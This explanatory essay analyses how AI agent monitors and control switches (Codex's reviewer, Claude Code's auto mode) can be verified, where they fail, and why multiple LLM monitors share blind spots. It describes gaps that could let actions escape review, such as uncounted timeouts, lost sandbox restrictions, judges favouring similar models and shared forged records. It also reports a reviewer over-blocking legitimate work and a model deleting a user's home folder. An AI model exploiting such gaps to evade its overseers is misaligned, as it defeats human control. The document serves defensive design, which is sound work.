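A test follows one sequence of events, such as a request, a denial and a retry, whereas model checking uses a program to follow every sequence a state machine permits. The program starts from the initial state, finds every state reachable in one step, and continues from each of those until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that breaks a required property, it prints the events that led there.

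Suppose a programmer writes code that treats an unreadable answer from the reviewer as "no objection". A model checker would print a short sequence of steps in which the agent asks to cross the boundary, the reviewer returns an unreadable answer, and the action runs. Ordinary tests find this mistake only if someone thinks to include an unreadable answer.

The counters are also part of the state. With at most nine denials, the last 50 reviews can be arranged in about 3.2 billion ways, though the limit of three denials in a row rules some out. An engineer could first check a smaller version that stops at four denials in ten reviews, which has at most 176 arrangements. That check would expose many of the same mistakes, but its result would strictly apply only to the smaller version.

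Temporal logic is a precise way to state the required properties. **G** means "at every step", **X** means "at the next step", and *p* **W** *q* means that *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, or forever if *q* never does.

| Property | In temporal logic |
|---|---|
| 1. No boundary-crossing action runs without approval | **G** (runs → approved) |
| 2. Losing the reviewer never causes an action to run | **G** (lost → (not runs **W** approved)) |
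| 3. Repeated denials end in a stop | **G** (limit → **X** stopped) |
| 4. An override covers one action only | **G** (retried → unused) |

Properties 1, 2 and 4 apply to each boundary-crossing action separately. "Lost" means the action's review failed or timed out. "Limit" means the third denial in a row or the tenth in the last 50 reviews. "Retried" means the agent retries an action because of an override. "Unused" means the user has approved this exact action for a retry that has not yet happened.

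### What the documentation settles

OpenAI's documentation supports property 2 most clearly. Codex does not run an action if it cannot build the reviewer's prompt, run the review or read the answer, or if a timeout occurs. The code change that introduced the reviewer in March 2026, *Add guardian approval MVP*, also applies this rule to any other review error. Someone would still have to check the source code to confirm that every error blocks the action.

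Property 1 holds only if "approved" includes standing permissions. OpenAI explains that its staff can approve a type of action for a whole session, and that fixed rules let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without review. Such permissions can be much too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". Property 1 would still hold for these commands, although nobody had examined what each one did.

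Anyone modelling Codex also has to check in the source code that every boundary-crossing action leads to a request. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix on 18 November for a fault in which permission updates and child threads (separate threads of work started from a main one) lost existing sandbox restrictions. An action in such a thread might have run without a request, so the reviewer could not have denied it. A model built only from the documented rules would include the restrictions and miss this fault.

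For property 3, the documentation describes a stop after repeated explicit denials within one turn. The limit is counted in reviews, and the agent can take any number of sandboxed actions between them. It is unclear whether a timeout counts as a "non-denial" that resets the count of consecutive denials. If it does, an agent that repeatedly received two denials and then a timeout would never reach three denials in a row, but the other limit would stop it at the 14th review. If every review timed out, neither limit on denials would apply, and OpenAI documents no separate limit on timeouts. The documentation also does not specify whether an unreadable answer counts as a denial.

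A stop order also has to interrupt the turn it was meant for. A release on 13 November fixed a bug that let a delayed stop order interrupt a later turn. The table of states leaves out the delay between sending a stop order and carrying it out, which an engineer has to model to find this kind of bug.

The documentation explicitly supports property 4, since an override applies to the exact denied action and allows one retry in the same context. It does not specify whether an unused override expires. "Exact action" is also ambiguous when a command runs a script, because the script can change while the command stays the same. Someone would have to check the source code to find out whether Codex compares only the command or also the files it uses.

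The result of such a check applies only to the version tested. OpenAI was still changing the reviewer's code in November, so an owner would need to repeat the check after an update that affects the switching logic.

### How Claude Code hands over

Claude Code has similar rules, but it usually asks the user in cases where Codex interrupts the turn. The table uses the November 2026 documentation for Claude Code.

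| Event | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Three denials in a row | Stops the turn | Asks the user about actions again |
| Further limit | Ten denials in the last 50 reviews of a turn | 20 blocks in total, after which it asks the user |
| No usable answer from the monitor | The action does not run | The action does not run automatically; in some cases the user can decide |
| User approval of a blocked action | One retry, with another review | Normally one action, unless the user grants standing permission |

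Auto mode resumes after the user approves the action in a prompt. The count toward the 20-block limit carries over from turn to turn, so the limit can catch blocks that accumulate too slowly to trigger the Codex limits. However, a long session can also reach it through false blocks alone. At the 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic measured on its staff's work, this would take about 5,000 checked actions on average.

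In Anthropic's original description of auto mode, repeated blocks ended the process in sessions without a user. By September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* stated that the blocked action does not run but Claude keeps working. The rule is the same in the November version. Repeated denials therefore no longer stop these sessions, so Property 3 does not hold for them.

Stopping the agent matters because each attempt gives the monitor another chance to miss a harmful request. If a monitor missed one harmful request in ten, independently each time, the chance of at least one miss would be 27% over three attempts and 88% over twenty. Real attempts often resemble each other, so the increase would usually be smaller. If the payment agent may try a harmful payment three times, its owner should still plan for a miss rate of about 0.017 per attempt to keep the total chance of a miss within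 a budget of 0.05.

Claude Code does have a limit for one kind of monitor failure. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews actions as part of the model's normal requests. If ten responses in a row arrive without a verdict, Claude Code ends the turn, or the whole run if no user is present. Before version 2.1.280, it denied each action but never stopped the turn. Codex could adopt a similar limit for timeouts.

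Claude Code can also deny an action if another program alters its input after the server has checked it, and Claude then has to submit the action again. A payment gateway gets the same protection if each verdict names one payment, its amount and its account.

### What failing closed costs

Both coding agents generally fail closed, which means they refuse actions that need the monitor's verdict when the monitor is unavailable. This prevents harmful actions from running unchecked, but every outage also interrupts harmless work.

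For the payment agent, the two choices compare as follows, counting outages alone and assuming that they affect harmful and harmless payments equally:

| Share of time the monitor is unavailable | Harmful payments executed a year if it fails open | Payments held a year if it fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 2 | 20,000 |

If the agent failed open, an outage rate of 0.05%, or 4.4 hours a year, would use up the whole allowance for harmful payments. Failing closed is therefore the better choice here, but at an outage rate of 1% it would delay 2,000 payments, more than twice the 800 false blocks expected from the classifier. The length of each outage also matters, because a single outage of nearly four days could make many payments late, while suppliers may not notice a series of one-minute delays.

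In Codex, the sandbox limits how much work stops when the reviewer is unavailable. If the reviewer were unavailable 1% of the time, about seven of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot would fail, roughly doubling the number of refused actions. The 9,280 actions inside the sandbox would continue. Anthropic's *Error reference* confirms that the actions Claude Code exempts from its classifier, such as edits in the working folder, also continue during an outage.

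A small fault can block every action that needs a check. In Claude Code before version 2.1.216, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, and auto mode denied every checked action until the token was refreshed. Claude Code now refreshes the token and retries the classifier once, which restores the monitor without letting any action run unchecked.

People may remove protections that stop them from getting work done. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests lead users to switch to full-access mode, which has no sandbox. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often in full-access mode without Auto-review, when the model tried to create a temporary directory and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. The sandbox and reviewer might have prevented these deletions,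 though the reports do not include the users' reasons for choosing full access.

An owner should therefore set targets for both the monitor's availability and its miss rate. During a long outage, the payment agent could hold new payments while a trained clerk releases urgent ones under a separate procedure with its own limit on failures.

### What a correct switch cannot prove

A reviewer that approved every request would satisfy all four properties as long as the switch worked. Every boundary-crossing action would have an approval, and there would be no denials to count or override. Model checking can prove that the switch obeys its rules, but evidence that the reviewer judges correctly has to come from tests such as OpenAI's recall measurements.

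The reviewer can also change while the switching rules stay the same. In an unofficial account, Vaughan (2026) reports that a Codex release on 9 July gave the reviewer new instructions, and it then treated ordinary uploads to private code repositories as data theft. OpenAI later withdrew the change. During such an episode, the switch could work as specified and still stop much of the agent's legitimate work.

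Even when all four properties hold, a stop can still come too late. The Simplex condition requires control to pass to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent the harm. If Codex interrupts a turn after the third denial, everything the agent has already done remains in place, and a half-finished data migration may still need repair.

Fixed rules allow a stronger proof for some harms. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes "deny" rules that block matching actions before the classifier sees them, and neither the classifier nor the user's instructions can override them. For the payment agent, such a rule could be:

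**G** (paid → registered)

Here "registered" means the destination is the account on file for that supplier. If the gateway checks the account number at the moment of payment, an engineer can prove that the destination is registered without knowing anything about the reviewer's judgement. The protection still depends on the register being correct.

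## Why the UK's flight-plan system and its backup failed together in 2023

If the supplier register had a wrong entry, every check that relies on the register would use that entry, so adding more such checks would not protect the payment agent. A backup only helps against failures that leave the backup working. NATS, which runs air traffic control over the UK, had a backup flight-plan system with its own power supply, data feed and equipment room. But on 28 August 2023, a single flight plan shut down both the main system and the backup within 20 seconds.

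### One flight plan, two shutdowns

Before a flight, the airline files a plan that lists waypoints, which are named points along the route. Eurocontrol, the agency that coordinates European air traffic, adds more waypoints and forwards the plan to NATS. Software at NATS works out where the aircraft will enter and leave UK airspace, and passes the UK part of the route to the controllers.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software found the flight's entry point into UK airspace and began looking for its exit point. It rejected the two nearest candidates because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in northern France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the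 code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it. It treated this as an error it could not resolve and disconnected itself from the controllers' system.

The backup took over and processed the same flight plan with the same software on the same type of hardware, so it reached the same result and disconnected itself too. The system had processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018 without this happening. NATS lists six conditions that all had to hold at once, and its tests had not included that combination.

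NATS had described the correct handling of duplicate names in a design document, but the manufacturer missed it when writing the code. The 2018 version happened to contain another check that would have sent this flight plan to staff and continued processing the others. NATS did not know about that check, and the manufacturer left it out of a rewrite in 2021. NATS discovered the loss only in June 2024. Replacing the model in an agent's monitor carries a similar risk, because the old model may have caught cases that no written requirement covered.

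### A safe stop that cost up to £100 million

The system stopped, as its designers intended. NATS explains that flight data is critical to safety, so software that cannot establish the correct data must not pass anything to a controller. As a fallback, staff typed in flight plans by hand. They could process about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour.

NATS also had four hours of stored flight data. But aircraft change their routes and departure times, and NATS estimates that manual updates can keep up with these changes for only about two hours. It therefore had to restrict traffic well before the stored data ran out.

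| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | The system and its backup stop |
| 08:59 | An engineer tries to restart the software |
| 11:00 | NATS limits traffic to 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | The on-call specialist arrives on site |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:32 | The stored flight data runs out |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the manufacturer |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer tells staff how to isolate the flight plan |
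| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last restrictions |

The restarts failed because the flight plan was still at the front of a queue. Each time the system reconnected, it received the same plan and stopped again. NATS took more than four hours to call the manufacturer's engineers, who then found the remedy in 19 minutes.

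The panel found no safety incidents caused by the failure, but only 5,592 flights used UK airspace that day, about 2,000 fewer than NATS had forecast. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total. NATS estimated that enough staff to replace 80% of the automatic capacity would cost £10.75 million a year. The panel agreed that this was not justified, partly because so much typing would introduce errors.

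The panel and NATS disagreed about whether the whole system had to stop. NATS argued that the software could not determine whether one flight plan was faulty or many, and that controllers need data on every aircraft. The panel concluded that the system should have been designed to set the faulty plan aside. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that a plan that had stopped the main system should not have gone to the backup.

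The backup's main purpose was to cover hardware failures. NATS uses different software in the redundant parts of its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but it considered this too expensive for flight plans. The panel recommended reviewing that policy, and the Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review* (2025) lists the review as complete.

### The beta factor

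Engineers use the beta factor to include shared failures in a reliability calculation. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partner. Suppose each of two monitors misses a share *q* of harmful actions, and either one can block an action. The model divides *q* into a part with a shared cause, β*q*, and a part with separate causes, (1 − β)*q*. Both monitors miss an action if the shared cause occurs or if two separate misses coincide:

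P(both miss) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, the results are:

| Beta | Shared cause | Coincidence | Both miss | Harmful payments missed a year, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.81% | 1.8% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.25% | 5.3% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 2 |

The payment agent's monitoring layer may fail on at most 5% of demands when the independent layer stops 99% of harmful payments. Two such monitors meet this limit only if beta is below about 0.47, even if outages and fallback failures add nothing. Without the independent layer, the limit is 0.05%. Two fully independent monitors would meet it if each missed no more than 2.2%, but at a beta of 0.1 each could miss only about 0.5%. Adding a second monitor with the same miss rate can reduce misses by at most a factor of 1/beta, however good both monitors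 are.

Engineers can estimate beta for hardware using a checklist in IEC 61508. They score how well the design separates the components, for example by routing their cables separately. They also score diversity, such as different technologies or design teams, and maintenance, including whether the same person works on both components at once. The total score corresponds to a beta between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the type of equipment.

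NATS's separate rooms and power supplies would have scored well, and its beta for power cuts may have been low. But beta was 1 for a software fault triggered by an input that both copies received. An agent's owner therefore needs to consider each type of cause separately instead of choosing one beta for a pair of monitors.

### Twenty-seven programs that shared mistakes

Using different software in the backup is one possible remedy. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The usual reliability calculation relied on the assumption that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes.

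Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

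Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer in 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures would have produced only about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). To test whether chance could explain the difference, Knight and Leveson calculated

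z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where K is the number of joint failures, n is the number of tests and P is the probability of a joint failure if the programs fail independently. A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. The result was 100.51.

Some of the shared faults came from subtle points of geometry. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Programs from both universities contained shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

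Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had lacked a disciplined process and tested too little, and that better-run experiments gave different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics' main experiment had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. NASA then led an experiment with 20 programs and a development process close to the one the critics recommended. Its results also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

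The critics also argued that a vote produces a wrong answer only if the failed programs give the same wrong answer. That may help when programs have many possible outputs, but not with two monitors that can only allow or block, because if both are wrong about a harmful payment, both allow it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

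Using different programming languages hardly helped. Shape of Code counted joint failures on 426 inputs among the Pascal programs and on 424 each among the Python and Rust programs. Only 429 inputs caused joint failures overall, so nearly all of them must have caused failures in all three languages. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had found no ambiguity behind the shared faults in their experiment, so a clearer specification may not be enough to prevent such faults.

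### Why hard cases defeat both monitors

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models such joint failures. In this model, some inputs are harder than others, so programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate.

In terms of monitors, imagine all the monitors that a given development process could produce. Let θ(x) be the share of them that would miss a harmful action x. This is the action's difficulty. The result follows in four steps:

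1. A monitor chosen at random misses x with probability θ(x). Averaged over all harmful actions, its miss rate is q = E[θ], where E means the average.
2. If the owner chooses two monitors independently, both miss x with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².
3. Averaged over all harmful actions, both miss with probability E[θ²].
4. The variance of the difficulty is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − q². Rearranging this gives

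**P(both miss) = q² + Var(θ)**

The independent result, q², is correct only if every harmful action is equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty makes joint misses more likely. In all four cases below, a single monitor misses 10% of harmful actions:

| Difficulty of the harmful actions | Variance | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every action has a difficulty of 0.1 | 0 | 1% |
| Half have 0.2, the rest 0 | 0.01 | 2% |
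| A fifth have 0.5, the rest 0 | 0.04 | 5% |
| A tenth have 1, the rest 0 | 0.09 | 10% |

In the last case, every monitor the process can produce catches the same 90% and misses the same 10%, so adding more monitors doesn't help.

Improving both monitors with the same test cases can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each program more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. If the owner trains both payment monitors on the same list of past forgeries, each will probably miss fewer forgeries, but they may both miss the same ones.

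The formula changes if the monitors come from different processes. The variance is then replaced by the covariance, which measures whether the actions that are hard for one monitor are also hard for the other:

P(both miss) = q₁q₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

When the covariance between two monitors' misses is negative, the pair does better than two independent monitors with the same miss rates. Suppose 15 of the 20 harmful payments a year are forgeries and five are duplicates. A language model catches all the forgeries but misses two of the duplicates, so its miss rate is 10%. A simple search for repeated invoice numbers catches every duplicate but no forgeries, so its miss rate is 75%. If their misses were independent, 7.5% of harmful payments would get past both monitors, but here none do. The owner should therefore choose a second monitor for how many of the first one's misses it catches, even if its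 overall miss rate is poor.

### How much diversity helps

Knight and Leveson never claimed that N-version programming was useless, only that its reliability may be lower than the independent calculation predicts. Four experiments give a failure rate both for single programs and for groups of three that vote:

| Experiment | One program | Three programs voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, 18 programs | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.4 times |
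| Ron and colleagues, 48 programs | 0.00039 | 0.00013 | 3 times |
| Knight and Leveson, 27 programs | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 18 times |
| NASA, 20 programs | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 times |

The first, third and fourth rows come from Knight and Leveson's reply to their critics. Knight and Leveson caution that Kelly may have deliberately chosen difficult test inputs, which could explain the high failure rates.

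Knight and Leveson's counts also show how much a second program helps when the system fails only if both programs do, as with two monitors that can each block a payment. On average, a single program failed on 702 of the million inputs, and a pair failed together on 13. Independent programs would have failed together on fewer than one. Adding a second program therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 54, compared with more than 1,900 if the programs had failed independently. In the beta-factor model, the observed reduction corresponds to a beta of about 0.02.

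The evidence supports using diverse monitors, but an owner should not expect a 54-fold gain. Those programs failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. If a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, adding even an independent second monitor with the same miss rate reduces misses only tenfold. The experiments also didn't include inputs designed to defeat several programs at once, which a forger might create. Language models also share many errors, which could reduce the gain further.

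A second monitor also adds false blocks. If each payment monitor wrongly blocks 800 payments a year and either can stop a payment, the total could reach 1,600. Requiring two of three monitors to agree before blocking would usually reduce false blocks, but a harmful payment would go through whenever two of them missed it.

The owner can measure joint misses directly by running both monitors on the same harmful test cases. If no case in a representative set of 60 gets past both, the joint miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would require 6,000 cases with no joint miss. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the far lower failure rates that life-critical software requires.

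### Tracing common causes in the payment agent

Test cases can miss a shared weakness that nobody thought of, so the owner should also look for common causes of failure in the design. In *Demonstration of Independence and Diversity in the BWRX-300 I&C Architecture* (2025), ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, expects a reactor designer to identify and group the causes that could affect several supposedly independent systems, and to name the design features that protect against them.

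For an agent's monitoring layer, the owner could work as follows:

1. List every component that the reliability calculation relies on, including the gateway, the fallback and any outside check.
2. For each component, write down its model, training data, prompts, evidence sources, cloud services, credentials, update schedule and operators.
3. For each item that several components share, work out which of them would stop if it became unavailable, and which would give wrong results if it were wrong.
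4. Separate the components where possible. Where they still share an item, assume a beta of 1 for failures of that item.
5. Switch off or corrupt each shared item in a test environment to check whether the list is complete.

Suppose the payment agent has two monitors. Monitor A uses the same language model as the agent, and monitor B uses another developer's model. Both read invoices through the same scanning program and look up accounts in the company's supplier register. The bank's check, which is supposed to stop 99% of harmful payments, also uses that register.

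| Shared item | Possible fault | Components it can disable or mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It accepts a certain style of forgery | Agent, monitor A |
| Training data | The past forgeries include no example of a new method | Monitors A and B |
| Prompt | The definition of a harmful payment leaves out duplicates | Monitors A and B |
| Evidence source | The register contains a forged account | Monitors A and B, bank's check |
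| Cloud service | The data centre loses power | Monitors A and B, gateway |
| Credentials | A thief obtains the administrator's password | Monitors A and B, gateway |
| Update schedule | A faulty update reaches everything on Monday morning | Monitors A and B, gateway |
| Operator | The clerk who entered a wrong account also reviews the blocked payments | Register, fallback |

Using a different company's model for monitor B deals only with the first row. The register is the most serious problem because a single forged entry can defeat both monitors and the bank's check. If forged entries let through just one of the 20 harmful payments a year, that would be 100 times the rate the owner tolerates.

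The telephone confirmation for changed accounts could stop such a payment, but only if the supplier's phone number comes from a separate record. A forger who can change the account number in the register may be able to change the phone number there too.

The scanning program could cause a failure like the one at NATS. Suppose a damaged invoice crashes monitor A, and the gateway passes the invoice to monitor B, which also crashes. If the gateway then holds everything, about 550 payments a day will wait. A clerk who needs five minutes per payment could release only 96 in an eight-hour day.

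Setting the faulty item aside is easier here than it was for NATS, because an unpaid invoice can wait, while an aircraft may already be in the air when its flight plan fails. The gateway should therefore hold any invoice that crashes a monitor, keep it away from the other monitor and continue with the rest. It could stop all payments after three such crashes in an hour, in case the fault is wider. The owner can test the hold rule by sending a deliberately damaged invoice through the scanning program and checking that the next payment still receives a verdict.

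## How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers test whether language models have the same blind spots by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. The owner of the payment agent can't find shared blind spots on a diagram, as they could a shared register or data centre.

### Wrong answers that match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three datasets. Two come from public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions. The Hugging Face leaderboard covers 349 models that answered 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covers 71 models that answered 14,042. In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions.

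Two good models often agree because both are right. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

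Random choice is a low bar, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth. They also examined which pairs agree most:

| Feature of the pair | Extra agreement on Hugging Face | Extra agreement on Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
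| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

On Helm, the accuracy of two models mattered far more to how often they made the same mistakes than whether they came from the same company. Choosing two strong monitors from different companies therefore adds less diversity than an owner might expect. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, for example, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

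### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the answers, right and wrong, and then remove the agreement that two accurate models would reach by chance. Their measure is called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

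For the observed agreement, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add the products for each question and average over all questions. If every question has k options, and the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, then

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two models answer ten questions with four options each, and each model puts all its probability on one option for each question.

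| Number of questions | Model 1 | Model 2 | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Right | Right | Yes |
| 1 | Right | Wrong | No |
| 1 | Wrong | Right | No |
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |

The observed agreement is 0.8. Each model is right 80% of the time, so the chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.653, and CAPA is 0.147 / 0.347 = 0.42. If the models had chosen different wrong options in the last row, CAPA would fall to 0.13.

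Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study judges, which are models that mark other models' answers. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because strong judges resemble strong models, which deserve high marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A monitor that resembles the agent may likewise accept the agent's mistake because it would have made the same one.

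They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. The results are correlations from multiple-choice tests, so they do not show why capable models make similar mistakes.

More recent models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 test pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means they err on exactly the same cases. In a wider comparison, leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about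 the same as the 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models.

### Less correlation does not always mean fewer joint errors

An owner might respond by choosing the monitor whose errors correlate least with those of the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that shows when this helps. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, then

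P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller models whose weights anyone can download. But the smaller models were wrong 34% of the time, compared with 11% for the leading ones. By the formula, two leading models from different providers would both be wrong on about 5.3% of cases, and a leading model and a smaller one on about 4.8%. The mixed pair's correlation is a sixth of the leading pair's, but its joint error rate is only slightly lower because the smaller model is wrong so often.

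Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 15 models to predict whether a statement was true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their classifiers from 0.36 to 0.26, but both classifiers still accepted a false statement 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for models from the same family. On average, the weaker classifier in a pair exposed only about two fifths of the better one's errors.

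### Can ordinary answers reveal which models fail together?

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether differences in how models generate answers predict shared failures better than differences in what the answers mean. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared all 703 pairs of models.

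Nobody can observe the generating process directly, so they estimated it with file compression. If two answers share structure, a compression program can store them together in little more space than one of them needs. With C for compressed length,

distance = (C(both) − C(shorter)) / C(longer)

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together, the distance between them is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. The researchers then removed the part of this distance that could be predicted from versions of the same answers with their bytes shuffled. This removes the effect of length and character frequencies and leaves differences in order and structure.

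Pairs of models that differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on each of ten benchmarks, even among pairs with similar accuracy and similar differences in meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. With structure held constant, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared wrong answers. Groups of five models selected for varied structure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups.

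The effect is small. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in the rankings, and it weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 when the researchers used better measures of meaning. The benchmarks also had fixed answers and involved no tools. An owner could use the method, which needs no labelled cases, to shortlist a second monitor but not to support a claimed miss rate.

### Different models, one faulty record

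Models with nothing else in common can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same faulty record, such as a forged entry in the supplier register. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) treat all the reviewers that one fault can reach as one fault domain. They count the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must approve, and one outdated reading reaches three of them, that number is one. Adding a sixth reviewer does not help if three approvals are still enough.

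In one example, an agent wants to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using it, while the network logs and the database's own status show active users. Three reviewers who checked only the monitoring service would all be relying on the same false report.

He and Yu simulated three reviewers with a fault in the evidence:

| Reviewers | Evidence | Unsafe approvals if two must agree | Unsafe approvals if all three must agree |
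|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Shared | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models | Shared | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |

These figures follow from what He and Yu programmed, including the chance that a faulty record misleads a reviewer. Real models might differ in how readily they detect an implausible record. He and Yu specified 120 tasks for testing this but ran no real models on them. Their count also omits any fault that the analyst did not list, such as a blind spot common to a model family.

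In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) used real models to check payments. Counting independent evidence sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for counting votes at the same level of safety.

### Why benchmark agreement is not a beta factor

The 60% from Helm does not establish a beta of 0.6, which would mean that one monitor misses 60% of what the other misses. Suppose two pairs of models answer 1,000 questions, and every model gets 100 wrong.

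| | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Agreement when both err | Chance that one errs when the other does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 10% |
| Pair 2 | 80 | 48 | 60% | 80% |

Both pairs have 60% agreement, but the models in pair 1 err independently, while those in pair 2 catch only a fifth of each other's errors. The Helm measure is uninformative for monitors that can only allow or block, because it would always be 100%. CAPA avoids this problem but combines misses and false blocks, which are not equally harmful, in one number.

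Benchmarks also include harmful actions that the agent would not propose. In deployment, a monitor checks only the harmful actions that its agent proposes, which are the ones the agent failed to recognise as harmful. Suppose the payment agent receives 1,000 forged invoices in a test, rejects 800 and proposes to pay 200. If the monitor were tested on all 1,000, it would miss 20 of the 800 and 30 of the 200. Its miss rate would be 5% on the full set, which just meets the limit that applies when another layer stops 99% of harmful payments. The miss rate would be 15% on the payments that the agent proposes.

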